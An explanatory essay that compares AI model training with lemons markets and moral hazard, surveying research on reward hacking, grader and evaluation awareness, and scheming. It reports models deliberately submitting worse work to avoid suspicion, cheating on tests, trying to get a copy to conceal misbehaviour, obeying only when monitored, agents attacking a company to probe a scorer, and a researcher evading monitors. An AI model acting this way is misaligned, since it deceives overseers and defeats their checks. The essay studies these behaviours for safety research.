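The published safety documentation for Claude Mythos, a model made by Anthropic, describes an incident in which the model obtained the correct answers to a task without authorization. It then deliberately submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A model that simply had a habit of doing whatever scores highest would have submitted the perfect solution.

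*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a study of models that had received rewards for misbehaviour, distinguishes mentioning a grader from acting because of one. When a user claims to be one of the model's graders, the study records whether the model's reasoning mentions the claim, whether it gives the grader as a reason to answer, and whether it shows suspicion of a test. A mention alone is evidence that the model represents the grader, while giving the grader as a reason is evidence of strategic use. But a stated reason may not be the real one, and Højmark and colleagues note that written reasoning often doesn't match the action that follows.

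A model can also cheat often without its motive being clear. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and reported the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model it had tested in its standard set-up (METR, 2026). It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task ruled out.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated often enough to make METR's measurement of it unreliable. METR estimates how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and METR trusted neither number.

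METR also saw the model reason about the evaluation it was in, which is evidence that the model represented the evaluation. The cheating rate alone doesn't show this, since a model may exploit bugs because training has often rewarded exploits. METR also believes its prompts and the exact wording of its tasks can affect the rate.

Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to judge a model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it might be in a test. Good behaviour under those conditions may not reveal how the model behaves elsewhere.

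### Cheating that spreads

Højmark and colleagues cite research by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) in which training on open reward hacking made models misbehave more on unrelated requests. This suggests that reward hacking is more than a collection of tricks for particular tests. One explanation is that such training teaches a model to distinguish the grader's approval from the real task and to pursue the approval.

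Developers can partly prevent this with "inoculation prompting", wording the training instructions so that they ask for the behaviour being rewarded. Rewarding the same behaviour can then lead to less misconduct elsewhere. So the spread of misconduct seems to depend on whether the behaviour broke the rules, as well as on whether it was rewarded. This suggests that the model represents something about the instructions it is breaking. But it may have no plan, just as a person who gets used to padding expense claims may become careless about other rules without planning to.

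### Three motives for the same behaviour

The economist asked whether we can infer anything about what a bakery owner knows from a rule such as "leave if $q$ is above $p$". A similar difficulty arises with AI models. In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed a "behavioral selection model" to predict which motives training would favour. They ask which patterns of thought would lead a model to act in ways that cause training to keep those patterns.

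A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes three kinds of pattern that could do equally well. Fitness-seekers pursue reward, or continued influence after training, for its own sake. Schemers pursue that influence as a means to some other long-term goal. Kludges are bundles of narrower aims that happened to be rewarded in training, such as writing code that recognizes the test cases or telling users what they like to hear.

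Suppose a restaurant manager grades waiters on how often they refill water glasses. Anna refills them because she enjoys getting high grades. Ben does it because he wants to become manager and run the restaurant his own way. Carl was praised once for refilling a glass and has done it ever since. All three keep their tables' glasses equally full, so however often the manager grades them, the grades won't show why each one does it.

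The manager might care because the waiters will respond differently when circumstances change. If the marks start to depend on bread, Anna and Ben will bring bread as soon as they hear about it, while Carl will keep pouring water until somebody retrains him. If the marking stops, Anna has no reason to pour. The glasses may also go unfilled once Ben is manager.

The follow-up argues that the same concern applies to AI. Motives that look alike in training can have very different results in use, and people who see a model reward-hack often don't ask which motive caused it. The follow-up also acknowledges a large gap in the theory. Selection during training may matter less than what happens when a model reflects on its own aims, or when many models influence one another after release.

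Researchers have tried three ways of telling such motives apart.

### When nobody is watching

A model that behaves well only when observed would seem to be planning. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary training could strengthen this pattern. They first gave an open model, Kimi K2.6, traits that they thought normal training might produce, including a strong wish to help as many people as possible, a view of rules as means to an end, and knowledge of how oversight works.

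They then trained the model on tasks with a business rule that conflicted with that goal. In one task, the model advised customers for a company that wanted everyone to buy the expensive plan, although the free plan always suited them better. The score rewarded both good work and following the rule. The model could check whether anyone was monitoring a session, and during training someone always was.

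A model that always obeyed and one that obeyed only when watched would therefore get the same score. Before this training, the model obeyed 1 to 18 percentage points more often when monitored, depending on the task. Afterwards, the gap was 43 to 95 points. In 92% to 100% of cases where it obeyed under monitoring, it had reasoned about oversight as a means to its goals, for instance that disobeying might get it withdrawn and leave future users without help.

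Training strengthened this strategy even though the scoring did not test for it. Obedient responses scored higher, and many of them already included reasoning about oversight, so rewarding obedience also reinforced that reasoning. By the Price equation, selection needs only a covariance between the reasoning and the score, so a blind process can produce strategic behaviour.

However, reasoning about oversight was already common when training began, because Mitrani Hadida and colleagues chose task wordings that made it so. When they gave the same training to a model without most of the implanted traits, its behavior showed no dependence on monitoring in two of the three tasks. It showed some in the third, but because the model was following the rule, not reasoning about oversight. They conclude that the implanted traits caused the effect. The full procedure worked completely on one other model,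 partly on a second, and not at all on the Nemotron models they tried.

A gap between watched and unwatched behaviour is also ambiguous by itself. Carl might pour more water when he sees a clipboard because it reminds him of the rule. Before training on the sales task, the comparison model obeyed in 47% of monitored sessions and 12% of unmonitored ones, a gap of 35 points, compared with 10 points for the model with the implanted traits. But when the comparison model obeyed, its reasoning was mostly about following the company's policy, whereas the other model's was mostly about avoiding withdrawal.

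### Looking inside the model

A model's written reasoning may leave out what drives its behavior, so researchers also examine its internal activity. They can use a probe, a simple program that learns to recognize a pattern in that activity, such as one that tends to appear when the model is being tested.

Wen and colleagues tried a probe on their programming model, which was trained with the flawed score. Earlier researchers had used a similar probe on a model that they had deliberately trained to write faulty code on cue, and it told faulty programs from sound ones with an accuracy score of 99.3%, where 50% is chance. The best probe that Wen and colleagues could build for their own model did little better than chance. We would expect this if their model had nothing like an intention to deceive. But the probe may have been built to detect the wrong pattern, so the result is only weak evidence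 for habit.

Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic, using probes to monitor Claude Opus 4.8, a newer model, found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. In some of these episodes, neither the prompt nor the model mentioned a grader.

A pattern of activity in a model might have no effect on its behaviour, just as a man's scan result has no effect on his choice when he buys his employer's default policy. Researchers can test this by suppressing the pattern and checking whether behaviour changes. Anthropic did this with another model, Claude Fable 5. Suppressing its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its score in training, so the model was using the representation. Because using it raised the score, training would tend to strengthen it, even though no one had set out to reward it.

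### Changing what the model believes about the grader

The waiters respond differently when the marks change, and Højmark and colleagues based their main experiment on the same idea. They did not simply tell a model what its grader liked, because a capable model may recognize this as a test. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 identified the contrast between user and grader, inferred what the researchers were looking for, and sided with the user.

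They instead trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewarded a certain behaviour and that OpenAI's leaders wanted the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed the roles. This reversal matters because a model that reads only that graders like a certain style of code may infer that users like it too, and adopt the style to please the users.

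One task forced the model to choose between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and breaking it to get the work done. The results come from copies of o3 saved early and late in the run:

| Copy of o3 | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Percentages get squeezed as they approach 0 or 100, so Højmark and colleagues often compare rates by their log-odds. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the rates in the two columns, the gap is

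$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}.$$

By this measure, it grew from about 0.7 to 4.2 between the two copies.

Across 14 coding tests, the grader's supposed preferences generally influenced the model more as training went on, but results changed little when the preferences of other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, were set against each other. The late copy had therefore not simply become more suggestible. Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it identified the right party on short programming tasks. Training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to reward-hack raised the average shift in favour of the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

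This experiment comes closest to establishing strategic use, because the copy's behaviour depended on a belief about its grader that the researchers had created. However, they could not rule out every difference between the two sets of documents. At the early stage, both sets made the model break fewer promises than before it read anything, perhaps by drawing its attention to honesty. The copies also lacked the safety training that a released model would get.

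In July 2026, agents acted on a false belief about a grader without any such experiment, when hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, not to steal the answers. They had concluded from a published description of the test that the scorer would check how they reached their answers, and they put great effort into getting around this check, which OpenAI had not included. The real scorer could not have rewarded that effort, so the explanation has to include what the agents believed about the scorer.

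### Habit or strategy

Most of this evidence is consistent with the models acting out of habit. Training on programming tasks rewards a model for passing tests, so a habit of looking for whatever the tests check earns reward, and perhaps so does a habit of writing a few sentences about it beforehand. Habit also explains why small changes of wording can affect how often a model cheats. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues cite research by Hopman and colleagues (2026), who found that unmodified models rarely schemed in realistic settings unless a prompt pushed them to, and that the scheming was brittle when it did occur. Much of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was also fairly open, which we would not expect of a careful schemer.

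This reading does not easily explain o3's behavior, because habits come from past rewards, and no past reward could have taught o3 to keep or break promises according to documents it had not yet read. The habit would have to be something like "find out what the grader rewards and do it". In a model that can form new beliefs about its grader and act on them, such a general habit is hard to distinguish from a strategy. It also has an advantage in training, because one such habit can score well on many different tasks, whereas a kludge needs a separate trick for each.

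Researchers can test how general the disposition is. The follow-up to the behavioral selection model predicts that a coherent reward-seeker would find new ways to get what it wants as it became more capable, while a kludge would probably not act competently in a situation unlike its training. The agents that attacked Hugging Face look like coherent reward-seekers, since they ran large joint projects over several days. But OpenAI had disclosed earlier incidents during training, which METR did not investigate, so the situation may have been less new to the agents than it seems.

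Even if the late copy of o3 was acting strategically, the experiment cannot show whether it resembled Anna or Ben. Højmark and colleagues say their definition of reward-seeking covers both models that value a grader's approval for its own sake and models that use it to protect another goal. While a grader is present, both kinds of model do what they think the grader rewards.

Motives get harder to identify as models improve. A later model that cheated less might be more honest, or it might be better at hiding its cheating. METR thinks the second is plausible because OpenAI told it about incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Access to a model's reasoning helps, unless training has taught the model to hide its plans. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a researcher who took the place of an AI model and, with modest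 effort, disabled or fooled the existing monitors. The monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming.

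## Where model training differs from a market

Unlike a used-car market, model training has no prices. The model cannot leave, whereas a car owner can decide not to sell. The people who judge the model are usually the people who built it, whereas car buyers had no part in building the cars. George Price's equation applies to both settings because it needs only a covariance between selection and quality, but it doesn't show when a decline stops, who suffers from it or whether anyone notices.

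### No price to fall

In a lemons market, a falling price drives out sellers of better goods, which lowers the price again. Training has no such cycle, because an answer's score does not usually fall when the model's other answers get worse. Some training methods compare each answer's score with the average score of a batch, but a decline in something the score misses does not change that average.

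The decline in training also stops at a different point. By the gradient formula, hidden quality stops changing once the score's gradient is zero, as it is at a smooth peak, however good or bad the quality is by then. A used-car market settles only when the cars still for sale are worth selling at the going price, and that price depends on the cars' quality.

Without prices, a decline can't feed on itself, but it can still be large. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof, the score reaches its maximum exactly where every omitted quality is at its lowest possible value, whereas the decline in the bread market with a minimum standard stopped well above zero.

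In the bread market, a falling price also warns that quality has dropped. Customers pay less because they have noticed that the average loaf is worse, so they get roughly what they pay for. In Yang and colleagues' training runs, by contrast, anyone who watched only the proxy judge's score would have thought that the model was still improving.

The loss also differs. When Akerlof's market closes, the owners still have their cars, which are as good as before, and people lose only the extra value that buyers would have got from them. Bankruptcy is harsher, since a failed bakery's bread is gone. When training goes wrong, the deal still goes ahead. A clinic that adopts a model trained to sound confident ends up with a worse model than it thinks it has, and perhaps a worse one than it could have had if training had stopped earlier.

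### Nobody walks out

In a lemons market, the best cars leave because their owners value them above the price. A model in training can't withdraw. The developer discards it, normally because it scored too low on a test.

Developers save copies of a model as it trains, called checkpoints, and discard many of them. A discarded checkpoint has a weight of zero in Price's equation, so it counts as an exit, as a bankrupt firm does. Whether discarding helps or harms depends on the test. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a case where it helps. Suppose that only 10% of training runs produce an aligned model, one that pursues what its developers intended, and that a test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of the others. Out of 1,000 finished models, 90 aligned and 90 misaligned ones will pass. A developer who trains one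 model after another until one passes therefore has a 50% chance of ending up with an aligned model, instead of 10%.

A different test could have the opposite effect. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, describes a test that favours models which confess to few mistakes. A mostly honest model with some small faults will admit to them, while a dishonest one can keep quiet. If half the candidates are honest, and 30% of the honest ones pass compared with 90% of the dishonest ones, only a quarter of the models that pass will be honest. As in a lemons market, more of the good candidates than the bad ones drop out, but none of them chose to leave and no price fell.

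The 50% figure also depends on the runs being independent. One commenter on the original post expected the developers' ideas to succeed or fail together, because alignment might be easy or hard in general. If there is an even chance that a fifth of the ideas work and an even chance that none do, the first run still has a 10% chance of being aligned. But a developer who keeps going until a model passes gets an aligned one 69% of the time in the first case and never in the second, for an average of 35%. Each failure also makes it more likely that none of the ideas work, and after nine failures that chance has risen from 50% to 85%.

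### Hidden type or hidden action?

Discarding models is selection among fixed candidates. Gradient descent changes a single model, so it looks more like moral hazard. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the two problems by timing. Adverse selection involves a type hidden before an interaction, and moral hazard involves an action hidden during it.

An example in the Alignment Forum post shows the difference, though the post doesn't use these terms. Alice and Bob each want to give a million pounds to somebody who speaks French. Alice stops people in the street and asks them to translate "I want a million pounds". The first person who can do it probably speaks French. Bob puts up a poster offering the money to the first person who can say the phrase in French, so the first passer-by looks up the translation and collects the money. Bob's poster changes what people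 do, whereas Alice is choosing among people whose French is already fixed.

Gradient descent is closer to Bob's method, except that nobody has to read the poster, because the procedure adjusts the passer-by until he can say the phrase. The post therefore predicts very different results if developers include the alignment test in the training score instead of saving it for the end. If every misaligned model that fails the test is only a small adjustment away from a misaligned model that passes, training will probably make that adjustment, and the chance of an aligned model stays at about 10%. The post presents this outcome as likely rather than certain because one can't calculate the path training takes from the set-up.

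Work on image-reading and other classifiers also supports the comparison with hidden action. Missing a case of pneumonia is far worse than raising a false alarm, and developers often build that difference into the score used to train the model. In both applications studied in *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025), it would have been better to train the model with a score that ignored the difference and adjust its predictions afterwards. For example, if a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, a hospital can train the model without that weighting, then call back every patient whose estimated chance of pneumonia is above 10%.

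They attribute this to a classifier having two tasks under one set of incentives, learning how to classify and choosing how to classify. A score meant to influence the choice also changes what the model learns to tell apart. Similarly, in Holmstrom and Milgrom's example, a bonus for one kind of teaching changes how much a teacher does of the other.

The comparison with a worker is imperfect. Moral hazard normally requires effort to be a burden to the worker, and effort is no burden to a model. The nearest equivalent is the model's limited capacity. A worker also has aims before anyone hires her, whereas LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that an AI has no inherent values because people program its objectives. Training is less deliberate than "program" suggests. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*,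 from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes developers pushing a model towards outputs that seem helpful, at the risk of teaching it to optimize for the wrong things. So the hidden action during training is the developers' own, because their software makes the changes and they can't tell from the score which changes it made.

Once training ends, the model's parameters are fixed, and what training produced is a hidden type to anyone deciding whether to release or buy the model. In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) admit that it is unclear what a "contract" with an AI would be, and suggest treating public release as the contract. Adverse selection then occurs when a model conceals bad aims to get released, and moral hazard when a released model withholds information from its users. Their definitions assume an agent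 that plans, but a model's type can be just as hidden even if the model has no representation of its evaluators.

| Stage | What the evaluator cannot see | Closer to |
|---|---|---|
| Picking among finished answers or models | How good each one already is | Hidden type |
| Gradient descent | Which changes raised the score | Hidden action |
| Deciding whether to release or buy a model | What training has made it | Hidden type |
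| Using it afterwards | What it does when nobody checks | Hidden action |

Gao and colleagues tested the first two rows and found the same rise and fall in both, so the decline doesn't depend on which problem we call it. The classification matters more for choosing a remedy. Rauba and colleagues recommend better monitoring or rewards tied to outcomes for hidden actions, and tougher screening for hidden types. Screening works best with a test that wasn't used in training.

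### When the buyer builds the car

A car buyer can take a test drive or pay a mechanic to inspect the car, but she can't rebuild it, run the factory again with a different rule, or cut one wire at a time to see what changes. Model developers can do the equivalent of all three. For example, Wen and colleagues also trained models on a better score, and Anthropic suppressed one model's representation of its grader.

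*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) compares specifying a reward with writing a contract that cannot cover everything. By that comparison, a developer can rewrite the contract whenever it turns out badly, without the other side's consent. This considerably weakens the analogy with a lemons market, because the developer has many more chances than a buyer to uncover quality that was hidden at the time of choosing.

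But the developer has to know where to look. A team that forgets some customers write in Swahili will probably leave Swahili out of both the training score and the final test. *Calibrating alignment evals*, a forum post, lists bias shared between training and testing as one reason alignment tests fail. It also points out that a 97% pass rate means little unless we know what share of faulty answers the test catches. Assuming no false alarms, about 3% of all answers are faulty if the test catches 99% of the faulty ones, and 5% are if it catches 60%. The test may miss every instance of a fault that the testers never thought of, whereas a car buyer can at least use a mechanic who learned his trade independently of the seller.

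Rerunning training is a weaker safeguard for the same reason. A commenter on the Alignment Forum reply observes that the same community, and perhaps the same few people, came up with all the ideas a developer might try. A second run may therefore have the same flaw as the first.

The developer's power to use a test as a training score creates a further problem, as Bob found. The reply argues that this can nevertheless be worthwhile. Let $A$ mean that a model is aligned and $T$ that it passes the test. The odds of alignment among models that pass are

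$$\frac{P(A\mid T)}{P(\text{not }A\mid T)} = \frac{P(T\mid A)}{P(T\mid \text{not }A)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not }A)}.$$

With the test held back, the odds that a passing model is aligned are 9 times 1/9, or even. Training on the test reduces the first factor, how much more likely aligned models are to pass, because more misaligned models learn to pass. But it may raise the second, the odds that a run produces an aligned model. Suppose training for good behaviour early, before a model can fake it, makes half of all runs aligned but weakens the test so much that aligned models are only twice as likely as misaligned ones to pass. The odds are then 2 to 1, better than before. If training on the test makes it uninformative without making any more models aligned, the odds are 1 to 9.

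Holding the test back is also expensive. Only 18% of the runs in the original example pass, so a developer needs between five and six on average, at a hypothetical cost of \$10 billion each in the reply. The reply suggests using spare runs to learn which training methods to abandon, rather than drawing from the same list until something passes. A developer who has trained on the test needs another test to measure how much the first has degraded, which is a difficulty for all these calculations.

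### Sellers who design what they sell

Economists have also studied goods whose owners choose their quality. In *Endogenous Lemon Markets* (Lichtig and Weksler, 2023), a seller privately chooses a project, sees its quality, and then keeps or sells it. In the paper's example, the safe project always has a quality of 1, while the risky one is equally likely to have a quality of 0 or 2. Whatever its quality, the project is worth half a unit more to a buyer than to the seller.

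If buyers trusted her to choose the safe project, they would pay 1.5. But then she would do better with the risky project, because she could sell a 0 for 1.5 and keep a 2, for an average of 1.75. Buyers foresee this, so in the only equilibrium she chooses the risky project and sells it only when it turns out to be a 0, for a price of 0.5. Each project is then worth 1.25 on average to whoever ends up with it, when it could have been worth 1.5.

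Average quality before the sale is 1 whichever project she chooses, so in this example her choice lowers the quality only of the goods offered for sale. Lichtig and Weksler point out that a seller may also choose a riskier project even if its average quality is lower. If the risky project's good result were 1.8 instead of 2, she would still choose it, and average quality would fall to 0.9.

They also show that the damage is limited. The seller can always choose the project with the best average and keep what it produces, so the total loss can't exceed the gains from trade, which are half a unit here. Training has no such automatic limit. A developer who keeps an old checkpoint can go back to it, but only if somebody notices the new model is worse.

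In *Pre-Trade Private Investments*, Dilmé (2019) considers an owner who can spend money on a car, a house or a firm before selling it, without the buyer seeing how much. If the buyer were sure that she had spent the money, he would offer a price to match, and she would do better to skip the spending and sell anyway. If he were sure that she hadn't, he would offer so little that she would rather improve the car and keep it. So she sometimes spends more and sometimes less, and because the buyer can't tell which, her hidden action creates hidden types. The buyer ends up worse off than if he could see the spending, and the seller no better off. If buyers compete, all the gains from trade disappear.

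Hermalin (2013), in *Unobserved investment, endogenous quality, and trade*, finds that a seller will sometimes invest, and some trade will take place, even when the buyer gets no evidence about the investment before or after the sale.

In all these economic models, the designer gains from somebody else's ignorance. A developer testing its own AI model has nothing to gain from fooling itself. Its failures during training come from what it doesn't know or hasn't thought of, so they can occur without a strategic seller. The temptation to mislead appears when the developer sells the finished model to someone else.

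### Selling the finished model

Selling trained models, unlike training them, involves prices and exit, because customers pay for models and developers can decline to sell one or give up on a kind that isn't profitable. *Getting In Contract with Large Language Models* (2025) compares an organization that adopts a ready-trained model to Akerlof's car buyer, because the organization can't see how well aligned the model is. The developer is the informed party, since it has its training records and private tests.

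More people also have a stake in the hidden quality in model training than in a market. LaCroix distinguishes developers and companies from the people an AI system affects. A model could be exactly what its developer wanted and still be a poor one for the person whose loan application it rejects.

In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026) model a contest between a developer and an outside evaluator who has tests for only some of the abilities society needs. The developer may know about abilities that the evaluator doesn't. They prove that if the evaluator commits to a fixed, published set of tests, there is always a possible world in which the developer's best response is not the best model for society.

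Suppose a model has limited capacity, so that the squares of its scores in English and Swahili can add up to at most 1. Society values both languages equally. If the evaluator publishes an English test, the developer will build a model that scores 1 in English and 0 in Swahili, an average of 0.5. The best possible model scores about 0.71 in each.

The proposed remedy is for the evaluator to keep the tests private and draw from them at random. If the developer thinks English and Swahili tests are equally likely, it will build the balanced model. This works even if the evaluator has no Swahili test, as long as the developer doesn't know that.

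The developer will eventually learn which language the tests use. Suppose it starts as if it had already seen one test in each language, and then sees eight English tests in a row. It now expects English nine times in ten and builds a model that averages 0.55, almost as bad as under the published test. Using more tests in each round makes the scores less noisy but lets the developer learn the language sooner. The evaluator can recover by learning from users' complaints and adding the missing language.

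Truong and colleagues tested these ideas in a simulation based on the results of 48 AI systems on MMLU-Pro, a large question-and-answer benchmark. The evaluator knew about only four of eight underlying skills. The shortfall kept growing if the evaluator never corrected its tests, but peaked and then declined if it did. The worst combination was publishing every test and rarely updating them, which they say many benchmarks do. They acknowledge that private tests are harder for the public to check.

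This remedy depends on a strategic developer who worries about a test that may not exist and prepares for it. Gradient descent can't do this, because an ability that never affects the score contributes nothing to the gradient. Even Yang and colleagues' practice of removing criteria at random could not make training account for a criterion that nobody had written. However, a model that has come to represent its evaluator might behave more like the developer. Knowledge that lets a seller exploit buyers can also benefit those buyers, as with the owners who paid for appraisals of their paintings.

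The model does not show that good developers leave the market. It has no price, and the developer's reward is the published score. Akerlof's lemons problem would require customers to pay the same for careful and careless models, and careful developers to leave the market as a result. Erlei and colleagues' experiment on AI adoption couldn't test this either. Developers may also be able to prove that they are careful. Belleflamme and Peitz (2006), in *Asymmetric Information and Overinvestment in Quality*, find that when customers can see how much a firm invests in quality, but not the result, the firm may spend more than it would if they could see both.

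Some AI systems might one day sell their own work. In *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning*, Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) model such a system as having a hidden type (its ability) and a hidden action (its effort). A client offers payment that depends on the result, and the system accepts or refuses. This case comes closest to a real lemons market, because a capable system can turn down a price meant for an average one. A good record of past work would help it get a better offer. Zhang and colleagues note that humans still make most of these decisions. They also don't assume that the system fully knows its own ability, which it has to learn by running experiments on itself that use resources.

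Hidden effort may already matter, since many customers pay by the amount of text a model produces. Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar point out that this rewards needlessly long answers. The reward goes to the company that sells the model, and the model can habitually pad its answers without any information about what customers are charged.

Rauba and colleagues treat the AI itself as the informed party. They describe a supervising model that divides a job among several others, each of which reads documents and reaches conclusions that the supervisor never sees. They argue that hiding information is rational for such a model when it has conflicting goals and private information and is aware of being overseen. But an information gap can arise without conflicting goals or awareness of oversight. A model that has read a long contract can leave out an important clause because summaries with fewer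 caveats scored better in training.

Developers may know less than these accounts suppose. If a flaw doesn't show up in either the training score or the developer's own tests, the developer knows no more about it than the customer does, just as neither the dealer nor the buyer knows that a particular new car is a lemon. The customer still gets a flawed model, but nobody holds back better ones because of it. The developer can later come to know more than new customers, who don't see the complaints it receives. Those complaints can come from everyone who uses the model, whereas a used car's owner learns its faults by driving it.
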